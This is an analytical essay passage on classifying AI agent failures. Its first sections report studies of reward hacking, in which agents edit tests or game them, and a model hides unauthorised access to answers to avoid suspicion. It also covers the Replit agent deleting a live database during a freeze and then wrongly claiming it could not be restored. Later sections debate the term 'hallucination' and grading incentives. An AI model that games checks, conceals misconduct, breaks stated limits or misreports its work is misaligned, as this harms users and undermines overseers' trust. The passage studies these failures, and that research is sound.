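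Later rates vary widely with the task, so no single rate establishes a general propensity to break rules. METR counted 18 cases in 789 runs of GPT-5, or 2.3 per cent, as *EvilGenie* (2025) notes. In early 2026, by Rogero's account, METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reports rates of 51 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 67 to 71 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the scaffolding. *CheatBench* (2026) covers ten categories of task and finds that current agents often cheat, at rates that depend on how the task is framed and what the agent's tools permit.

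In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the rule harder to dispute. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the specification, so they used the pass rate as the cheating rate.

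With one altered result per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks set in large codebases but only 2.9 per cent of the short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone, as instructed, and wrote code that satisfied them without solving the problem. The version with conflicting tests shows how much the instructions and the setting matter:

| Tasks with conflicting tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
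|---|---|---|
| Short problems, looser prompt | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict prompt | 1% | 33% |
| Large codebases, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Large codebases, strict prompt and a way to hand over to a person | 9% | 12% |

The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but no program could do both. An agent that cheated under that prompt broke one instruction to follow the other, so it is doubtful whether the cheating counts as a violation. The strict prompt specified which instruction took priority, so the cheating that still occurred under it is a better candidate for a violation.

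The last two rows look like Reason's situational violations. The strict prompt told agents to stop at a flawed test, but the scaffolding kept returning failed attempts to them until they had used up their turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run and call for a person by submitting a set phrase, most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models disappeared. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1, so the lack of a way to end the run does not explain all of the cheating.

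### Do agents know that they are cheating?

What agents write as they work gives some idea of how often they recognise a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH*, two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking, and a language model then classified what the agent had written in each. In 43 per cent of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 17 per cent, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway.

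Only that smaller group clearly meets the knowledge condition. An agent can describe a shortcut accurately without treating it as forbidden, just as a new employee can explain how the office avoids a form without realising that it is compulsory. Rogero quotes a finding by Thaman that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes in another benchmark included an explicit rationale, and that models often framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A person who wrote that way might be making excuses or sincerely think that no rule applied.

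Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 was instructed to stop a program from using outdated option names, but the test had been altered to require the program to prefer one of them. Claude wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had made up the excuse on purpose or misunderstood the task. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation.

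*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that such hacks are deliberate, on two grounds. Models acknowledge the rules of a game in their written reasoning before breaking them, and dismiss legitimate alternatives. Also, a model that hacks once in a run almost always hacks again. The first ground is stronger. Repetition rules out random error, but a player who had misunderstood the rules would also break them repeatedly, as would a system whose training had reinforced the move.

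### Knowing violation or reinforced behaviour

Even a trace in which the agent states the rule and then breaks it can be read in two ways. It may show a knowing violation, in which the system represents both the rule and the gain from breaking it, and acts on both. Alternatively, training may have strengthened whatever raised the score. On this reading, the model can correctly state what designers want because its training text contains many discussions of cheating, but that ability does not influence what it does during the task.

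METR's prompts don't show which of these readings is right. An agent might cheat despite being told "Please do not cheat" because it is determined to break the rule, or because cheating has been reinforced and the instruction doesn't affect it. The fall in GPT-5's cheating on short problems from 92 to 1 per cent is more informative, because it shows that a clear enough rule can control the behaviour. But we can infer little from it about the runs in which the agent had the rule and broke it.

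People also break rules out of habit, and a habitual violation is still a violation. A commuter who has driven the same road at ten miles an hour over the limit for years may no longer think about the sign, but he brakes when he sees a police car. That response to a change in consequences is one reason to say he is still knowingly breaking the rule. The equivalent test for a model is to change the information it has about the consequences or the rule and see whether its behaviour changes.

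Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a test of this kind at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents about what the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

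The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. A habit of finishing tasks regardless of what the grader rewarded would have produced similar rates in both cases, so the late version's beliefs about the grader affected its conduct, and this effect grew over training.

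This comes close to the commuter who brakes for the police car, but it does not show whether reward hacking in general is knowing rule-breaking. The documents changed beliefs about who wanted what, while the promise stayed the same. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. Højmark and colleagues exclude from their definition of reward-seeking any system that reaches high scores without representing the grader, and it remains unclear how much everyday reward hacking is of that simpler kind.

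A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on documents that differ only in whether the designers allow a particular shortcut, and reward both copies equally for using it. Researchers could then compare how often each copy uses the shortcut and how often it hides having done so. Hiding matters because a model that knows the rule may use the shortcut just as often when it is forbidden, but take care not to get caught. If the copy that believes the shortcut is forbidden uses it less or hides it more, its knowledge of the rule affects its behaviour. If the copies match on both measures, the second reading is right and the stated knowledge has no effect on behaviour.

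Some evidence of concealment already exists. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Without an experiment that varies the rule, the stated reason and the action could still be a learned pattern with no causal link between them, but that is harder to argue when the action itself consists of hiding something.

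Rogero reports Anthropic's finding that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. A technique called inoculation prompting mitigated this. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that when it hacks it is following instructions. The result suggests that a model's information about what the rules permit affects its learning, but researchers do not yet understand why the technique works, and it has known gaps.

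The usual remedies are redesign for errors and sanctions for violations, but this division does not transfer well to AI. Ezell and colleagues warned that penalties can teach a model to conceal violations. Redesign reduces reward hacking whether the hacking is an error or a violation. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the impossible tasks to near zero, though it also reduced performance on the ordinary ones. *Every Model Cheats* cites a separate benchmark of 13 models in which hardening the environment cut exploits by 88 per cent.

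### The Replit deletion

Experimenters can hold the rule fixed and vary other conditions, which is seldom possible with real incidents. The public record of an incident may also contain little information, as it does for one of the best-known cases.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had declared a freeze on changes, and a file of standing instructions contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

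80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes at length from the agent's explanation. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had run a database command without permission, thinking it would be safe because another tool had reported "No changes detected". It also wrote that it had violated the directive in the file.

The freeze was only a written instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this should never be possible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that two days after the deletion became public, Lemkin complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze and that the agent had just broken another one. It also quotes him as saying he had told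 the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The warnings may not have concerned the freeze, because he said this in a video that also covered other errors, including a database of 4,000 invented people.

Each of Reason's categories gives a plausible description of the deletion:

| Description | What would have happened | Evidence needed | Evidence in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent meant to act on the development database and acted on the live one | Text before the command that names the development database as the target | Masad's statement that an agent in development deleted production data, which fits but does not show what the agent was aiming at |
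| Lapse | The freeze had dropped out of the agent's input, or had too little effect there | The exact input at the time of the command, and reruns with the freeze moved to the end | The agent cited the written directive afterwards, which does not show that it was in the input beforehand |
| Mistake | The agent wrongly concluded that the command was harmless | Reasoning before the command that relies on the "No changes detected" message | The agent's later account |
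| Violation | The agent had the freeze in its input, identified the command as a breach and ran it anyway | Reasoning before the command that mentions the freeze, and reruns in which changing the freeze changes what the agent does or hides | The agent's later account, and a second broken freeze |

Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so outsiders cannot fill in the third column. NDTV reported that Masad promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

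Two of the descriptions could also both be true. A freeze on changes forbids harmless changes as well as harmful ones, so an agent that knew of the freeze and thought the command was safe would have committed a violation and also made a mistake about the command's effects. The second broken freeze is weaker evidence of a knowing violation than it seems, because an agent that keeps losing track of an instruction will breach it repeatedly without deciding to.

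Wang and colleagues' taxonomy of failures between people and agents, built from 695 incidents, includes a category that coders can use when they have only public reports. A "boundary violation" occurs when an agent reaches or acts beyond what users understood they had delegated. The Replit deletion clearly fits. Unlike Reason's definition of a violation, the category requires only that a limit was broken, not that the agent knew about the limit and chose to break it, so coders can apply it without knowing anything about the agent's intentions. For the same reason, they can't use it to determine whether the agent needed a better memory, better information or different training.

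### The claim to have panicked

The agent said that it knew the rule and gave a motive for breaking it, but several features of the exchange make its account weak evidence of either.

Lemkin's questions contained much of the agent's confession. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" In the confession that Wang and colleagues quote, the agent admits to deleting "the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". An investigator would have trouble using a human witness's statement obtained this way. Lemkin also had the agent score the severity of its own conduct, which it put at 95 out of 100. Goedecke observes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed the agent hard, even asking for an apology letter to Replit's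 support team.

The order of events in the story is also a problem. The agent wrote that it panicked because the database appeared empty, and that it then ran the command that destroyed the data. If the database was already empty, the panic came too late to explain the loss. If it still held data, something else made it look empty, and an investigation should start by finding out what. The published account does not mention this problem.

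The agent told Lemkin that Replit could not restore the database and that every version was gone. Lemkin could check this claim, and it was wrong. The rollback worked, and Replit's introductory documentation described the feature. An agent that misdescribed a documented function of its own platform is not a reliable source on what happened inside it several steps earlier.

Language models also apologise when a user's message calls for it, whether or not anything happened. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer told ChatGPT that it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive in an earlier conversation, and asked it to revisit that advice. The conversation had never taken place, but ChatGPT readily apologised for things it had not done.

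*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether better explanations come from better judgement. It asked six frontier models to identify the text by a teenage author, revealed the answer, and collected the models' explanations over 603 sessions. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only four sessions. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the one most affected by it. The study covers a single, narrow task, but it gives a direct reason not to treat a frank and detailed confession as a sign of insight.

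Sarkar (2024) argues that a true explanation of a system's output derives from the process that produced it, whereas a model asked to explain itself only generates more text that isn't grounded in that process. This may be too strong as a general rule, since a model can reread its earlier reasoning and report it correctly. In that case, though, the earlier reasoning is the evidence, and an investigator can read it without the model's help.

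People also give false explanations of their conduct. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people invent plausible reasons for their choices and believe them. Investigators of human accidents therefore check testimony against other evidence. If a control-room operator says he panicked, his colleagues may have heard him shout, and psychologists know much about how fear narrows attention. No comparable evidence is on record for the Replit agent. People often write "panicked" after a disaster, so the word's appearance in the agent's reply can be explained without an inner state.

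An investigator can still get leads from the account, which mentions an instruction file, a command and a message from another tool. Replit's logs could show whether the agent had read the file, when it received the message and whether the database was empty before the command ran. The repairs Masad announced did not depend on the answers. They were automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would no longer rely on the agent's word about what it had deleted, and that he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong.

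## Whether "hallucination" is the right word for false AI output

The Replit agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore his database, but the rollback worked. Many people would call that statement a hallucination, the same word they use for invented court cases, wrong birthdays, summaries with added details and commands that rely on a nonexistent folder. Critics object that a hallucination is a disorder of perception, and that a text model perceives nothing. The word is also a problem for classification because these failures may have little in common except that the output sounds right.

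### From sharper faces to false statements

The word "hallucination" had changed meaning before it was applied to AI. According to *Neuropsychiatric symptoms in brain diseases*, Cicero used its Latin ancestor to mean misleading or equivocating. The psychiatrist Esquirol later brought the word into medicine to describe the firm conviction of perceiving something when no external object has affected the senses.

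*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* traces the term "hallucination" in generative modelling to computer vision software that turned low-resolution pictures of faces into high-resolution ones. Hallucination was useful there because face recognition needed sharp images and often only blurred ones were available. The software was designed to fill in detail that the input did not contain.

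Text researchers kept the idea of output that goes beyond the input, but in their field the extra material was usually a fault. For example, a translation unrelated to the original sentence is a failure even if it is fluent. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists definitions by year. Most of those from 2019 and 2020, including one for text summarisation, are based on how the output compares with the input, not on whether it is true.

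As "hallucination" came into general use, its emphasis shifted to whether the output is true. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* defines a hallucination as well-formed text that is factually incorrect, and notes that Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year. Chatbot users usually supply no source document with their questions, so the answers can only be checked against facts about the world.

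### Unfaithful to a source or false about the world

Both meanings are still in use. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they call the standard definition. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

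Two other definitions use the word "confabulation". The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), uses it for false content that a system presents confidently, and for output that diverges from the input or contradicts the system's earlier statements. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

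Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923. The summary gives the correct year, 1932. Whether the model has hallucinated depends on the definition, and the verdicts change if the summary copies the article's error instead:

| Definition | Summary says 1932 | Summary says 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or unfaithful to the source | Yes | No |
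| Plausible falsehood | No | Yes |
| NIST's "confabulation" | Yes, because it diverges from the input | Yes, because it is false |
| Wrong and arbitrary | No | No, if every rerun gives 1923 |

The common division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations does not settle whether the word is right for false output. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. The year 1932 contradicts the prompt but is not false. In research on summarisation, "extrinsic" usually means that the source neither supports nor contradicts the output. If the summary correctly added that the bridge is made of steel, the addition would be an extrinsic hallucination in this sense.

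*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes current definitions of hallucination as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. It separates factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which violate the instructions or the source. Other recent definitions are broader. The one in *Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations in Dentistry* includes output that nobody can verify. The one in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* includes output that deviates from what the user expected, so even a correct answer counts as a hallucination if the user expected a different one.

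### Perception without a stimulus

Østergaard and Nielbo (2023) call the term imprecise and potentially stigmatising, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that a hallucination, in psychiatry, is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. An Undark essay, *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), adds that such language encourages the belief that AI works much like the human brain.

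The objection is strongest for models that handle only text. Models that receive images or sound can report things that are not in the input. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested several models on medical scans and found invented findings in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments, or 74.4 per cent. The rate was lower when the models had clinical information about the patient (67.4 per cent) than when they did not (81.4 per cent). The information may have helped the models interpret the scans, or let them guess the findings without relying on the scans.

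*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* defends part of the comparison with human hallucination using Whisper, a speech recogniser that sometimes transcribes words nobody said. One theory holds that people hallucinate when prior expectations overpower the evidence of their senses. Similarly, when Whisper receives poor audio, the patterns it learned in training dominate. The paper does not claim that Whisper implements the brain process the theory describes. The likeness is in how each combines expectation with weak evidence, and it does not require the machine to experience anything.

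The stigma objection would stand even if the comparison were accurate. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, prefer "AI misinformation" out of concern for people who experience hallucinations. That label avoids psychiatric language but doesn't describe how the false output arose. Østergaard and Nielbo, who asked GPT-3.5 for advice on alternatives, suggest more specific terms such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization". These terms describe faults in reasoning, so they fit a conclusion that does not follow from its premises better than they fit a wrong date that involved no reasoning.

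### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

Smith and colleagues recommend the term "confabulation", which in psychiatry means producing false details without recognising that they are false, as can happen in dementia or after brain injury. They argue that the term describes how models generate text from learned patterns and context, without implying that models are conscious.

"Confabulation" still implies something about the system's state. A person who confabulates fills a gap in memory without noticing. Some false answers from language models fit this description, but Simhi and colleagues' models also made errors despite having the information needed to answer correctly, so there was no gap to fill. Orgad and colleagues' probes make the "without noticing" condition hard to apply. The stigma objection also applies, since confabulation is a symptom too.

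Smith and colleagues extend the confabulation analogy to anatomy. Clinicians often see confabulation after damage to the right side of the brain, and the paper compares a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right. Human oversight would then take the place of the right hemisphere. Human checking is a sensible precaution in medicine because of the models' error rates, whether or not the anatomical comparison holds.

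NIST chose "confabulation" as its main term and notes in a footnote that some commenters consider "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphic. The footnote does not raise the same concern about "confabulation", which is equally anthropomorphic. Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" would also not remove the ambiguity, because NIST defines "confabulation" very differently from Farquhar and colleagues.

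"Fabrication" refers less to memory than to the output, and means that the thing described does not exist. The term fits an invented court case or a reported finding that is absent from a scan. It fits a wrong birthday poorly, because the date is real but attached to the wrong person. The term also suggests intent, since people who fabricate evidence do so on purpose, but a false citation does not establish intent.

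Calling false output "bullshit" makes a claim about the system's attitude to truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* presents an argument by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), along with the definition from Harry Frankfurt that it draws on. For Frankfurt, a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, and what he says may even be true, whereas a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them. The philosophers distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write convincing text rather than to represent the world.

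This explains why checking matters even when an answer sounds sincere. But it is too broad as a category of failure because it applies to correct answers as well as false ones. A hospital that wants to reduce wrong doses cannot use a label that also covers the right doses. Indifference to truth is also a doubtful description of models that developers have trained further to answer correctly. The hard kind requires intentions, which raises the same difficulty as the slip.

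Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the three most popular metaphors (hallucination, confabulation and bullshit). In the theory they use, a metaphor explains one domain by mapping parts of a better-understood domain onto it. It can fail because the two domains are too dissimilar, because nobody can supply a workable mapping, or because the supposedly familiar domain is itself unclear. They ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for these mistakes. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* reaches a similar view on different grounds: "hallucination" presupposes perception, while "confabulation" and "bullshit" presuppose an agent with some stance towards truth.

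### The case for keeping the word

One defence of "hallucination" is that a technical term can move away from its original meaning, as "bug" and "virus" have in computing. Researchers define the word by the output, so on this view its history does no harm. Kalai and colleagues use it throughout while noting that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Psychiatrists also took the word from earlier, non-medical use, so the clinical sense is not the original one.

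Ji and colleagues also favor "hallucination" because a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, much as false text can be as fluent and natural as true text. The comparison is about how hard the failure is to detect, and it alerts readers that confident prose may be inaccurate. Smith and colleagues concede that people understand "hallucination" more readily than "confabulation".

The defence answers the objection about origins, but it depends on people agreeing on what the word means now. Programmers can usually agree that a program has a bug without settling what "bug" originally meant. But two people who know all the facts about the bridge summary can disagree about whether "hallucination" applies, because they learned different definitions.

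### How training on true text can produce falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain plausible falsehoods without referring to perception or memory. They first show that pretraining, in which a model learns to match the patterns of a large body of text, leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

Their proof links generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid. They divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test because it gives each output a probability. An output is classified as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

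The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to false output:

- It accepts an error. The model then gives that error a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes write it.
- It rejects a valid statement. The model then gives too little probability to something true. If its probabilities match the training text overall, the missing share must have gone to other outputs below the threshold, and most of these are errors because there are far more ways to be wrong than right.

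Together these give a lower limit on the rate at which the model writes errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid outputs / number of errors) − δ

The 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. The δ term is a weaker check because it uses only one threshold. It takes the outputs to which the model assigns a probability above that threshold, and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's training score.

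For example, a question about a person's birthday has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. In the version of the formula for questions, the second term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 20 per cent of the test items, it must give a wrong date at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.005 = 0.395 of the time. No pattern connects a name with a date, so true birthdays are hard to tell from false ones, and a model that cannot tell them apart will write false ones.

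How often a pretrained model gets facts wrong depends on how many facts appear only once in its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new, using the share of past observations that appear exactly once. For example, if many species in an ecologist's sample appear only once, the next animal is quite likely to belong to a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to facts. By their reasoning, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

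The word "about" allows for a correction that shrinks slowly as the data grow. With a million training examples, the exact theorem guarantees only that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 8 per cent, and with 100 million, at least about 18 per cent. Einstein's birthday isn't a problem because it appears many times in the data, but a date that appears in a single obituary is.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, established a version of the result without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". It also pointed out that any model which gives every string some probability will hallucinate occasionally, so the useful question is how often. *Innovation* (2026) returns to the difference between whether a model hallucinates at all and how often it does. It notes that one form of the 2023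 bound weakens as the body of text grows and eventually guarantees nothing, unless one adds an assumption about how probabilities are distributed. It also derives new lower bounds on the rate.

Hallucination is not inevitable for every AI system. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It avoids errors by giving up calibration. The proof applies to models trained to match the distribution of text, so it does not explain why the problem persists after the later stages of training, which aim at useful answers.

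### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

For those later stages, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, offers partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains falsehoods.

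Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, Model A responds "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 10 right. If the test gives one point for each right answer and none for anything else, A scores 60 and B scores 70. B ranks higher, although it has made 30 false statements and A has made none. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, B falls to 70 − 30 = 40 and A stays at 60.

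The same reasoning applies to a single question. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score without a penalty is simply p. That is always more than the zero for "I don't know", even for a birthday guess with a chance of 1 in 365. With a penalty k for a wrong answer, the expected score is:

p − k(1 − p)

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and penalizing wrong answers by k = t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the probability p of being correct is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, but the paper gives 2, which looks like an arithmetic slip.

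| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When wrong answers lose points, a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever the expected score for that answer is positive. Some exams for people already penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to include such a penalty and state it in the instructions. They think separate hallucination tests will have little effect while most other tests reward guessing.

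This account also bears on whether "bullshit", which implies indifference to truth, is the right word. Under right-or-wrong grading, even a student who bluffs in an exam, a natural example of such indifference, gets the best expected score by guessing the answer most likely to be true. Training a model this way rewards it for tracking the truth as closely as it can, but not for admitting when it has failed to. "Bluffing" describes this better than indifference does, although it again implies an intention to conceal.

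The argument about grading explains actual models less well than the proof about pretraining does. The arithmetic shows what a score-maximising system would do, but Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Developers can also reward models during training for admitting uncertainty, regardless of how public benchmarks score it. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, OpenAI claimed significant advances in reducing hallucinations with GPT-5 in August 2025, though performance remained uneven across tasks. That progress came while right-or-wrong grading was still the norm, so the grading does not determine the hallucination rate.

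A penalty also works only as well as the model's estimate of its own accuracy, so it does nothing about the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found. Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations but does not change the incentive, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing.

### Does the label pick out one kind of failure?

The bridge example suggests that "hallucination" may do poorly on the agreement test. A coder who looks for unfaithfulness marks the 1932 summary as a hallucination and the 1923 summary as correct, and one who looks for falsehood does the reverse. Across the two summaries, their observed agreement is 0 and their chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is −1. Careful coders can therefore disagree completely when they use the same word with different definitions, though two items chosen to illustrate this don't measure how much coders disagree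 in practice.

Published hallucination rates have the same weakness. *Psychological First Aid by AI* counted hallucinations in 9 of 49 answers from ChatGPT-4 and 24 of 49 from Gemini. Its examples include invented names and locations, but also unrequested guidelines and role-play in scripted dialogue. *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* applied the word to reasoning errors in a medical exam, such as ChatGPT equating a risk of 1 in 100 with 10 per cent, and reported rates from 7 per cent for Bing and GPT-4 to 22 per cent for Bard. The two sets of figures are not comparable because the researchers counted different things, and replacing these old models with newer ones would not change that.

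Coders would probably agree much more often if they used a fixed definition. Two coders who have the article should usually agree on whether a summary matches it, and anyone can test for arbitrariness by asking the model the same question again.

Agreement would not give the cases a common cause, except at the most abstract level. Kalai and colleagues attribute them all to the model's inability to reliably separate valid outputs from errors, but they list several reasons for that inability. Birthdays and letter counts show how different the reasons can be. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. Letters are hard for the model to count because it receives words in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so the error did not come from a missing fact. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the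 word out and counted reliably. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, or problems too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

AI errors in medicine show a similar mixture. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study by Kim and colleagues that linked more than 64 per cent of the hallucinations it identified to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review advises caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset. If the figure holds more widely, teaching models more medical facts would not prevent most hallucinations.

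Farquhar and colleagues reject the broad category of "hallucination" because they consider it unhelpful to combine different mechanisms under one name. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right answer (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D), although the instructions were identical. They separate such arbitrary errors from consistent errors caused by bad training data, from falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning.

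The remedies differ along similar lines:

| Failure | Measure likely to help | Where that measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| A rare fact that the model did not learn | Look the fact up, or reward "I don't know" | The search finds nothing and the model guesses anyway |
| An answer that changes between runs | Ask several times and flag disagreement | The model repeats the same wrong answer |
| A misconception copied from training text | Correct the data or train further on accurate answers | The correction misses related misconceptions |
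| A miscounted letter | Have the model work through the word step by step | The model skips the steps |
| A summary that departs from its source | Compare the summary with the source | The source is wrong |

"Hallucination" therefore groups errors that don't share a cause and only partly share a remedy. Checking an output before anyone relies on it helps with all of them, but it also helps with almost any other kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues' narrower category does better because it is defined by variation between runs, which is also what their method detects. Even the errors in this category may have more than one cause, since an answer can vary because the model lacks the fact or has learned it only weakly.

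In the Gemini CLI case, the word "hallucinated" conveys only that the agent's commands relied on a folder that did not exist. A more precise record would include whether the failed attempt to create the folder returned an error message. If it did, the agent's next command conflicted with its input, and the developer should find out why the message had no effect. If the attempt failed silently, the agent had no sign that anything was wrong, and the fix is to make the tool report failures or have the agent check that the folder exists.

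## "Laziness" and other labels that attribute a motive, mood or disorder

"Hallucination" describes what is wrong with an output, but other everyday labels give a human reason for the failure. Users call a chatbot lazy when it writes five items of a list of ten, and the Replit agent's output attributed its deletion to panic. Two researchers have drawn up a manual of disorders for machines.

A student is lazy if he could write the essay, has good reason to write it, and holds back the effort. If he doesn't know the subject, the problem is ignorance, and if he stops after two pages because the teacher set a two-page limit, there is no problem at all. To call an AI system lazy in the same sense, an investigator needs evidence that the system could have done the whole task and that nothing else cut the work short. Several other causes produce the same short answer:

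| Cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| The answer reached the maximum output length | See whether the text breaks off at the limit |
| Training favoured short answers | Give the same requests to versions of the model from before and after that training |
| Someone chose a low-cost setting | Rerun the request at a higher setting |
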